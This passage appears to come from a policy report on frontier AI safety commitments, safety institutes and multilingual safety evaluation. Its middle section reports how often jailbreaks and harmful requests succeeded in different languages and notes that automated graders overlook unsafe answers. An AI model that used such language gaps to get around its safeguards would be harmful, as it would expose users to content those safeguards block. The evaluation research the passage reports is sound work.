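- say what it would do if a model reached one

The companies promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They also promised to be open about how they were carrying out these commitments and to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in assessing their models.

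The text gives companies wide discretion. Each one chooses its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has exceeded a threshold. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, once to qualify the use of outside evaluations. Companies can also change their approach if they publish their reasons. But the text is strict on two points. It should be possible to assess whether a model has exceeded a threshold, and the pledge to stop has no exception for a company whose rivals do not stop.

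### Who published a framework

Twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, which evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise found that eight of the companies had not published one, including all three from China. Mistral and Z.ai still had none in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

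Compliance by the deadline is harder to establish. The civil society tracker cited by the ITU found that ten of the original sixteen companies had at least partly complied, the same number that have now published something. Some were late, including xAI, which released its final framework in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit.

The deadline probably made a difference. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those companies might well have kept publishing theirs without a summit, but it is less likely that Naver, G42 and Amazon would all have written one within the next sixteen months if nobody had asked them to.

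### How reviewers scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed grading. It scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent. The low scores therefore partly reflect a demanding standard, but most companies also fell well short of what their competitors had already written.

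The thresholds were a particular weakness. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition, and no company scored above 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. These gaps make it difficult to meet the Seoul requirement that people be able to tell when a model has breached a threshold.

SaferAI graded only the commitments written in the frameworks, so a company with careless practices could still score well if its framework was carefully written. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

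The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on much more than their safety frameworks. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including benchmark results, protection for whistleblowers and military work, using evidence available up to 3 June. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

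Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers can add the safety controls they need. This objection is reasonable for some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

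The table gives the institute's grade for safety frameworks alone, which is closer to the Seoul promises than its overall grade.

| Signatory | What its policy said it might halt (December 2025) | SaferAI score (December 2025) | Future of Life Institute framework grade (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Development and deployment | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Development and deployment | 33% | C+ |
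| G42 | Development and deployment | 24% | – |
| Meta | Development and deployment | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | Development and deployment | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | Development and deployment | 18% | – |
| Amazon | Deployment | 18% | – |
| xAI | Deployment | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | Development | 16% | – |
| Magic | Development | 11% | – |
| Naver | Deployment | 10% | – |
| Cohere | Neither | 8% | – |
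| Z.ai | No framework | – | D- |
| Mistral | No framework | – | F |
| 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute | No framework | – | – |

The reviewers broadly agree on the ranking, but they differ on Meta and Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contained more explicit promises, while Google DeepMind's relied on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

### The pledge to stop

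The most demanding Seoul promise was to stop developing and deploying a model if its risks stayed too high. METR checked published policies for conditions that would halt deployment and conditions that would halt development. Only six policies had both, so at the end of 2025 fewer than a third of the signatories had published a policy covering the whole pledge.

Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute reported that four of those six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's February 2026 policy replaced its promise of a unilateral pause with a promise to consider one, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. METR's December count may already have included some of these weaker clauses, because METR recorded only whether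 a policy had any halting condition.

The companies have a serious argument for the change. If the most careful developer stops, a less careful one may overtake it, and the public may be no safer. But they could have made this argument in Seoul, where they signed a text without this exception. A pledge that depends on what rivals do may also never take effect, because each company can wait for another to act first.

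Companies also promised to explain any changes to their frameworks. SaferAI's researchers found that some had weakened theirs without clear justification. Without change logs, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment. xAI's draft framework, for example, contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in tests of hacking ability. The following month, xAI published its final framework without them.

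### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

The best-documented complaint about a specific model concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released it on 25 March 2025, calling it "experimental", and within days made it free for all its users. It published no safety report with the model.

On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that Google had still not published one. Google had also not answered their question about whether the British or American institute had tested the model. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that an experimental release was limited and meant for collecting feedback, and that a report would follow when the product was ready.

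On 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model, Google published an eight-page report with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added 17 pages of detail, in which it concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. In the new pages, it mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

The campaign group PauseAI UK then organised an open letter to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Sixty British parliamentarians had signed it by the time it came out on 29 August, and three more signed later. The signatories included MPs, peers, bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) called the release a "troubling breach of trust". It asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports,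 and to say which governments and outside groups test each model and when.

Google replied in TIME that it was fulfilling its Seoul commitments. It named three outside testers (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and said that the UK AI Security Institute had also tested the model. But Google had given the institute access only after releasing the model.

Whether Google broke its word depends on the clause:

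- **Reporting capabilities and limitations.** The companies promised to do this publicly, but the text gives no deadline. A report that arrives three weeks late is much less useful, yet it does not clearly break the promise.
- **Assessing risks before deployment.** Google says it did so, and the text requires outside evaluation only "as appropriate". Since the headquarters of its parent company are in the United States, the British institute was not even Google's "home government" under the commitments.
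- **Explaining the role of governments.** This is the strongest part of the complaint. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* calls Google's silence an explicit violation, because journalists had asked directly and got no answer. Google could reply that this clause has no deadline either, but it took about five months to answer a simple question.

Google's weakest defence is that the release was "experimental". If a company could call a release a trial while offering the model to hundreds of millions of people, it could avoid nearly every promise about deployment.

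Other companies had done as badly or worse. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after the tool's release, and xAI had not published one for Grok 4 by the time the letter came out. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, said his group chose Google because Google DeepMind is based in London.

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Google published safety results with the release, though again without naming the outside testers. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in November, the month of the launch, and in December Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among Gemini 3's testers. The letter may have helped, but EU rules for general-purpose models, which had taken effect in August, also gave Google a reason to be prompt.

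### The institutes and their network

Governments made fewer checkable promises than companies did. The clearest came at the Seoul summit, where leaders supported creating and linking AI safety institutes, and governments have mostly followed through.

| Network member | Institute or equivalent | Founded | Reported resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | November 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce that preceded it |
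| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | November 2023 | $10 million in March 2024 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | About 23 staff |
| EU | AI Office | May 2024 | – |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | May 2024, from an existing centre | S$10 million a year |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | At least 30 staff planned |
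| Canada | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| France | INESIA | January 2025 | – |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years |
| Kenya | None announced | – | – |

The network's membership did not exactly match the list of Seoul signatories. Germany and Italy agreed to the leaders' declaration, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, but neither was among the network's first members. Kenya joined without having signed the declaration. Australia took eighteen months to announce the institute it had supported in Seoul.

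Britain's AI institute still tests frontier models and studies safeguards, although its name and its place in government have changed. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Critics took this to mean that it would not work on bias. In July 2026 the institute moved into the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which puts it closer to the head of government.

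The American institute's purpose changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would still evaluate commercial AI systems for national security, but it would also represent American interests abroad and guard against foreign regulation of American technology that the department considered burdensome. An institute founded around the time of the Bletchley summit was now expected to resist some of the rules that other summit participants might write. It was renamed again in October 2026, and its current name includes "Super Intelligence".

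The network dropped "safety" from its name too. Since December 2025 it has been the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator. The new name describes its work fairly accurately, since members compare methods and run joint tests, but it commits them to less, because a government can support measurement without agreeing that anything is dangerous.

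Companies have a mixed record on their Bletchley promise to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit: 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given the British institute the access they had agreed to. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, said many companies were waiting for Britain and the United States to settle on common procedures. By February 2026 the institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release.

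The AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 models since it was founded, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It had shared most of the results only with governments and the companies. There may be good security reasons for this, but outsiders cannot tell how many of the tests took place early enough to affect a model's release.

### From promise to law

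The voluntary framework became part of the law in Europe and California. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause systemic risk. Companies that sign its Code of Practice must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

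Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. None of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index has taken a public position on the code. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and has not done so, though it may have shown one to the regulator under the code.

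California's 2025 law SB 53 is closer to the Seoul commitments on this point. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours for ordinary reports.

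SB 53 leaves much of the framework's content to the company, which has to explain how it sets its thresholds but can set them high. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework. A promise to "consider" a pause is also much easier to keep than a promise to pause. By making these promises enforceable, the law may therefore have given companies a reason to make them vaguer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their pause pledges, though competition would explain this at least as well.

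Britain did not turn the promises into law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the government planned to make the voluntary commitments legally binding and give the AI Safety Institute more independence. Peter Kyle, later the minister responsible, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" companies to share their test results. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to align more closely with the Trump administration.

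### Whether soft promises prepare hard rules

Supporters of voluntary commitments say that such commitments prepare the way for law, because companies learn to write frameworks, lawmakers see that it can be done, and the law then requires everyone to do it. The European and Californian rules fit this description fairly well. Both rely on the kind of document the Seoul text asked for, and both cover the same subjects as company policies, so METR can quote the rules and the policies together.

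But the timing suggests a smaller role for Seoul. The European Parliament's vote on general-purpose models and the first company framework both came before even the Bletchley summit. Seoul probably had more influence on what the European code asks for than on whether Europe would have one. The summit made an existing idea common enough for lawmakers to treat it as normal.

The opposite claim is that voluntary promises delay law by giving governments an excuse to wait. When Computer Weekly asked the British government in May 2024 when it would push for mandatory commitments, officials replied that the voluntary Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". But the later delay was reportedly due to American policy, so Britain might have had no AI law in 2025 whatever the companies had promised.

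Both claims seem partly right. The promises gave usable wording to lawmakers who already wanted to act, but they also made it easier for reluctant governments to defend their reluctance. The process can also reverse, as it did in the American federal government. President Biden's executive order built on companies' promises to the White House, and his successor rescinded the order.

### What a monitor would need to record

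Arguments about compliance last so long partly because nobody keeps an official record. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes translating a company's broad commitments into controls, as auditors do in finance. Controls are specific actions that a reviewer can check. For example, "Explain how governments are involved" might become "within 30 days of release, name every government body that had access to the model and the date its access began", which a reviewer could answer with yes or no.

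The Gemini case shows how much of such a record already exists.

| Seoul promise | What to record | What is public about Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and explain changes | Every dated version, with reasons for each change | Google published versions in May 2024 and February 2025 |
| Assess risks before deployment | Dates of the tests and of first public use | Released on 25 March; Google says it tested earlier but has given no dates |
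| Report capabilities and limitations | Date and content of each report | Reports on 16 and 28 April |
| Explain the role of outsiders | Who had access to which version, and from when | Three outside testers, and the British institute after release |
| Keep risks below thresholds | Result for each threshold, and who approved the release | A summary of results |

The record should also include each company's own definition of deployment, since Google's dispute with the parliamentarians depended on that definition. A model that employees use for months before its public release may need separate dates for internal use and release. The Future of Life Institute found that some of OpenAI's external testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

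Checking the promises against public documents takes little work. Stelling and colleagues had a little over 100 pages of frameworks to read. Velasco and colleagues want the summits to have a secretariat, and one or two people there could keep the record up to date. The rest of the checking is much harder because it requires seeing test results that companies will not publish. The institutes are the obvious candidates to do this, but they depend on companies for voluntary access and might hesitate to criticise them. An institute with a legal right to the results, as the EU's AI Office has, would be in a stronger position.

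Governments also need a record of their own promises. At Seoul, ministers promised shared risk thresholds. To track that promise, a monitor would have had to record which ministry was responsible, what it had drafted and why the Paris statement did not mention the subject.

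## Whether a safety test done in one country holds in another

A shared risk threshold, like the one ministers promised at Seoul, is useful only if a test result means the same thing wherever people rely on it. Orembo reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, when he opened the Global Dialogue, argued that safety travels with the technology once countries align how they test AI systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. Researchers can check part of this claim by giving one model the same test in several languages, and the AI safety institutes have published three such exercises.

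### The joint testing exercises

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot exercise in November 2024. A larger group tested models in ten languages in February 2025 and AI agents that July. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later published exercise.

The February exercise is the most informative about language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from eight countries and the EU made more than 6,000 translations of about 700 English prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore gave the prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and fluent speakers judged whether each answer was acceptable. The published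 results label the models A and B without showing which is which.

On average, 85.1 per cent of model A's answers and 73.7 per cent of model B's were acceptable. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, but all were within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Most of the institutes also reported on the languages they had checked.

| Language | Finding | Disagreement between automated and human graders |
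|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Jailbreaking succeeded 64% of the time with one model (26% in English) and 33% with the other (23%) | 18.9% |
| Telugu | Some incoherent or off-topic answers | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | Some answers gave a warning, then part of the harmful content | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 21 of 496 answers unacceptable in Farsi but acceptable in English | 8.9% |
| French | Average gap with English of about 1% | 8.3% |
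| Korean | In 127 jailbreaking cases with different results, 98 attempts worked only in Korean and 29 only in English | 6.7% |
| Kiswahili | Results differed by up to 31 points between the two models | 5% or less |
| Cantonese | No significant gap, but one model answered half the prompts in English | 5% or less |
| Malay | Answers sometimes mixed in similar languages | 5% or less |
| English | Worse than other languages on privacy | 5% or less |

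English was not always the safest language. On privacy, model B did about 14 points worse in English than in the language where it did best. The average gap between French and English was small because larger gaps offset each other. Both models did better in French on private information but clearly worse on jailbreaking. A single figure for "safety in French" would mislead a buyer who cared about only one of these.

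Some of the differences would matter to an ordinary user. For a Farsi prompt about a neighbour making unlicensed firearms, the advice in English was to avoid him and report it, but the advice in Farsi was to talk to him directly.

The exercise was limited to one run per language, had few annotators for most languages, and tested two models that were not among the most capable of their time. Translation also spoiled some prompts. One relied on a T. S. Eliot poem being under copyright, but the Cantonese annotators applied Canadian law, under which the copyright expired in 2016. A few French answers passed only because the model had misunderstood the request.

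The July exercise gave two AI agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages to test whether they would help with fraud or leak sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that one agent behaved safely in 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14 to 35 per cent. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but there was no consistent pattern across languages. Technical failures were common, some caused by badly translated software tools, so small differences mean little. Pass rates were much lower than in the conversation tests. The models and tasks differed, but the results suggest that moving a model from conversation to agent work may affect its safety more than moving it from English to Hindi.

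### Whether automated graders can replace people

Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so testers often have another AI model grade them. In the February exercise, the automated grader disagreed with human graders on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages. The disagreements usually involved answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. The automated grader often marked these answers as safe because of the warning.

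Japan published enough detail to show how far an automated grader can differ from human annotators. Both models were given the same 400 prompts, and the annotators judged 111 of the 800 answers unacceptable. The grader caught 52 of these and passed the other 59. It never rejected an answer that the annotators had accepted, so all its errors on acceptability made the models look safer. An automated test would have reported 6.5 per cent of answers as unacceptable, compared with 13.9 per cent according to the annotators.

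The annotators could see the grader's verdicts, which may have made them agree with it more often. In July, the institutes kept the verdicts separate. Disagreement with the annotators then ranged from 15 to 36 per cent for one automated grader and from 23 to 41 per cent for another. It was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili had been among the four languages with the least disagreement in February, so a grader that works in a language for one kind of test may not work in that language for another.

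Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. South Korea's four reviewers disagreed in several cases, and sometimes a reviewer changed their verdict after looking at an answer again.

### Studies in African and Asian languages

Smaller studies have found gaps in languages that the institutes did not cover. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, with 75 harmful prompts. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave between five and eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, or 35 out of 375 altogether. The test used machine translation and an automated grader, and both could have distorted the results. A model with no failures in 75 prompts could also have a true failure rate of up to about 4 per cent. Even so, the difference between zero and 9.3 per cent is unlikely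 to be due to chance.

Translated prompts may also miss dangers that nobody would think of in English. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) therefore covers the norms and harms of Southeast Asia, using 21,640 human-verified samples in eight languages. Leading models and safety filters did worse on it than on English texts. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) also found critical gaps in models tested in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

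In its first report, published in July, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says that AI still struggles to perform well across languages and cultures. According to Orembo, the Panel described systems that translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides" and confused categories of disease. Such errors can be fatal in medicine. The Panel also found AI least predictable in the low-resource settings where much of the Global Majority lives. But it reports that some health workers in poorer places already provide better care with AI tools adapted to local languages.

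### What an overall score can hide

An invented example shows how a model with this kind of weakness could still get an excellent score. Suppose that 95 per cent of the items in a safety test are in well-covered languages and the model passes 99 per cent of them. The other 5 per cent are in a second language, where it passes 80 per cent. Its overall score is:

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 80% = 94.05% + 4% = 98.05%

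A health ministry might reasonably take this to mean that the model fails about one item in fifty, but for a clinic that works only in the second language, the rate is one in five. If the clinic's nurses asked 200 questions as difficult as the test items, they could expect about 40 unsafe answers, rather than the four they would expect from the overall score. Everyday questions are probably easier than test items, so the real numbers might be lower, but the clinic would still be much worse off than the score implies.

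The model could fail every item in the second language and still score 94.05 per cent. The scoring also gives the model's developer little reason to help the clinic, because raising the pass rate in the well-covered languages from 99 to 99.9 per cent would add more to the overall score than raising it in the second language from 80 to 95 per cent.

Publishing a separate score for each language would reveal the problem, but the test also needs enough items in each language. If the test had 1,000 items, only 50 would be in the second language. If a model passed 40 of those 50, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 per cent.

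### Which failures a better test could catch

A better test could catch most language failures. At the New Delhi summit, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that speakers of some local languages describe a woman's waters breaking, a sign of labour, with words that literally mean "thrown away water". A model that takes the phrase literally could miss an emergency. Testers could find this error before release if a midwife who spoke the language wrote some of the prompts. The main obstacle is the number of languages. Africa alone has more than 2,000, and Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, is working on about 50.

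Other failures come from the conditions in which a model is used, even when it processes the language correctly. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) notes that only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization's threshold for universal health coverage is 4.45. Advice to send a patient for a scan may be safe in a London hospital but useless in a clinic with no scanner, and a nurse with a long queue has less time to notice a bad answer. This is a practical concern because OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million plan in January 2026 to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

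Ireri and colleagues compare the problem to the World Health Organization's malaria eradication campaign, which began in 1955. The campaign used much the same strategy everywhere and succeeded in many regions, but it failed in Africa, where public health systems were too weak to support it. Iluobe and Selvan write that Ireri and colleagues "show" that evaluations designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to Africa. "Show" is too strong, because Ireri and colleagues argue the point well but did not test any models. A trial in several clinics, some with reliable power and enough staff and some without, could provide the missing evidence. It could also catch many of these failures, though only in clinics similar to those it covered.

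No test of a model can make up for missing institutions. Suppose the clinic's model gives the wrong dose only once in 10,000 answers, an excellent test result. Without a regulator or a working court, a patient who got that dose would still have no remedy, and other clinics could repeat the mistake because nobody had told them about it.

| Cause of failure | Could a better test catch it? | What else it would take |
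|---|---|---|
| Language | Mostly, with prompts written and graded by fluent speakers | A separate published score for each language |
| Local use | Partly, through trials where people will use the model | Checks after release, as staffing and conditions change |
| Missing institutions | No | Incident reporting, a regulator and a way to get compensation |

### Results that do carry over

Some results clearly hold across borders. If British testers find that a model has a dangerous capability, other countries can take the result seriously without repeating the test in Kiswahili. A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability probably carries over fairly well too, because most models are most capable in English, although the joint exercises did not check this.

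Test results about refusals carry over between countries less reliably than results about capabilities. Most of the language gaps in these studies concern safeguard tests, which measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, rather than capability tests, which measure what it can do. A government could therefore rely on a foreign institute's finding that a model has dangerous knowledge but still check whether the model withholds it in local languages.

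The joint exercises also give some reassurance about safeguards, since results in every language were fairly close to those in English. The remaining gap may be shrinking as developers do more safety training in other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* interprets its result as the gap that remains after two more years of such training.

Ireri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. They think African conditions are more likely to expose faults that a model has everywhere than to create new kinds of fault. This gives richer countries a selfish reason to pay for tests in Africa, because a fault that first appears in Kampala could later appear in London.

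A harm threshold set in one country may not suit another, even when the test itself works in both. Anthropic and OpenAI define catastrophic or severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ireri and colleagues calculate that a loss of $200 billion would be about 6 per cent of Britain's GDP but 150 per cent of Kenya's. They propose a limit of 5 per cent of a country's GDP, which for Kenya would be about $6.5 billion. A model that could help criminals do $10 billion of damage in Kenya would count as a severe risk under their rule but fall well below the companies' financial threshold.

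### Who can run the tests locally

Kenya has taken on more of the network's testing. In February 2025 its team judged and analysed the Kiswahili answers. By July it was also writing tasks, and it contributed ten on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks, and the scoring followed a framework designed by the lead institutes. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises.

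Poverty alone does not explain why Kenya has no documented model runs, since Canada has none either. The records do not show whether either country wanted a bigger role. Adan and colleagues treat the Kenyan team as an AI safety institute with permanent staff and a multi-year mandate, but they found no public evidence that it has its own computing power. Without its own computing power, Kenya would struggle to repeat a test after a developer updated its model.

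They also examined twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa. African teams had a high degree of independence in only two, one by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI and one by South African university researchers. Neither was expensive. One of Sunbird's studies needed about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips, and the South Africans had no outside funding. By contrast, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona, but no African institution designed it or analysed the results, even though the study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. More computing power would help, but African teams also need the expertise and authority to decide what to test.

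Civil society groups and researchers are trying to share that expertise. The Global South AI Safety Research Network began at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 with five founding organisations, including Digital Futures Lab in India and ITS Rio in Brazil. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists its first projects:

- safety and performance tests in more languages
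- a classification of gender-related harms
- guidelines for governments that buy AI
- better evaluation methods
- assessments of AI tools for health workers

The buying guidelines may have the quickest effect. A health ministry that can't test a model itself can still refuse to buy one that lacks a separate score for each language its clinics use. Companies at the summit had promised to support tests in more languages, which should make such scores easier to demand. But Amir Banifatemi, a Cognizant executive at the launch, said that companies face no penalty for being unsafe. Balaraman Ravindran, whose centre in Madras is another founder, warned that several similar networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate.

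*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) suggests a temporary working group under the Africa AI Council, a smaller step than the African Union institute that Orembo wants. The group would be quicker to arrange but, because it is temporary, could not keep testing each new version of a model.

A permanent institute could do so if it had its own computing power, the right to publish its findings, and access to models before their release. None of the five African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues studied had documented such access, so their results came too late to affect a developer's decision to release a model.

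## What nuclear, aviation and finance bodies show about enforcement

AI safety institutes mostly depend on companies' permission to test models. Inspectors in some other fields have stronger authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can send people to measure a country's uranium. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits the officials who license a country's pilots, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) judges whether a government does enough to stop money laundering. None of the three has police, so they rely on governments or banks to impose consequences for violations.

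### How nuclear inspectors check a country

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every state without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency (US Department of Energy, 2021).

A country first declares the type and amount of its nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that the declaration is correct and complete, according to the Arms Control Association. The work is largely accounting. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the government's reports, measure the stock, and install cameras and tamper-proof seals to monitor it between visits, according to the IAEA's overview. Routine inspections may be unannounced, but they are limited to agreed points through which nuclear material is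 expected to flow.

Accounting can show that declared uranium is still in place, but it can't rule out a secret plant. Many countries have therefore accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more sites, usually at 24 hours' notice, and lets them collect environmental samples outside declared locations.

Inspectors also need to know how large a loss of material matters, so they use the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for waste. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* lists the current values, including 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, and has reminded Iran of this target (IAEA, 2025). Some critics think the values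 are far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by NRDC, an American environmental group, that they should be about an eighth of their current size. If so, a country could divert enough material for several bombs before the loss counted as significant.

The IAEA's safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons are binding, but its work on reactor safety is largely advisory. It publishes safety standards that governments may adopt or ignore, and it sends foreign experts to review a plant when the government invites them. Governments evidently accepted much more intrusion to prevent new nuclear weapons than to prevent accidents. The AI institutes' voluntary testing is closer to the advisory work.

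The binding checks also apply unequally. Countries the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states have only voluntary agreements, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. The countries with the most dangerous programmes therefore have the fewest duties to admit inspectors.

### What happened when Iran broke the rules

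If the IAEA's board finds a violation, it can refer the matter to the UN Security Council. In June 2025 the board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement, after two decades of disputes about undeclared material. The same month, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran has kept inspectors away from those sites since.

The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, says International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors cannot verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. If all of it is enriched to 60 per cent, the highest level Iran has reached, it contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) says the IAEA reported in November 2026 that its only inspections in the previous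 quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

Earlier Security Council resolutions against Iran are back in effect, according to the US government's *U.S. Statement* (2025). The resolutions have not reopened the sites either. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

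The inspectors did well at documenting Iran's failures over many years, and governments knew about them. But inspectors need a country's cooperation to gain access, and after the bombing they knew less about the uranium than before. An AI agency would face the same difficulty with any government willing to accept the consequences of denying it access.

### How aviation audits get their force

ICAO has 193 member states, and an elected council of 36 of them adopts its standards. A government can legally depart from a standard, but it must notify ICAO of the difference so that other governments know about it.

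ICAO also audits national regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how auditors examine a country's aviation laws, its licensing and how it resolves safety problems. If a government seems unable to oversee its airlines or airports properly, the auditors can identify a "significant safety concern", but they cannot ground aircraft.

National regulators can punish countries that fall short of International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) itself assesses whether other countries meet those standards, and it can bar the airlines of a country that doesn't. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum. A government that neglects its regulator therefore risks losing routes that its airlines need, even though ICAO itself has punished nobody.

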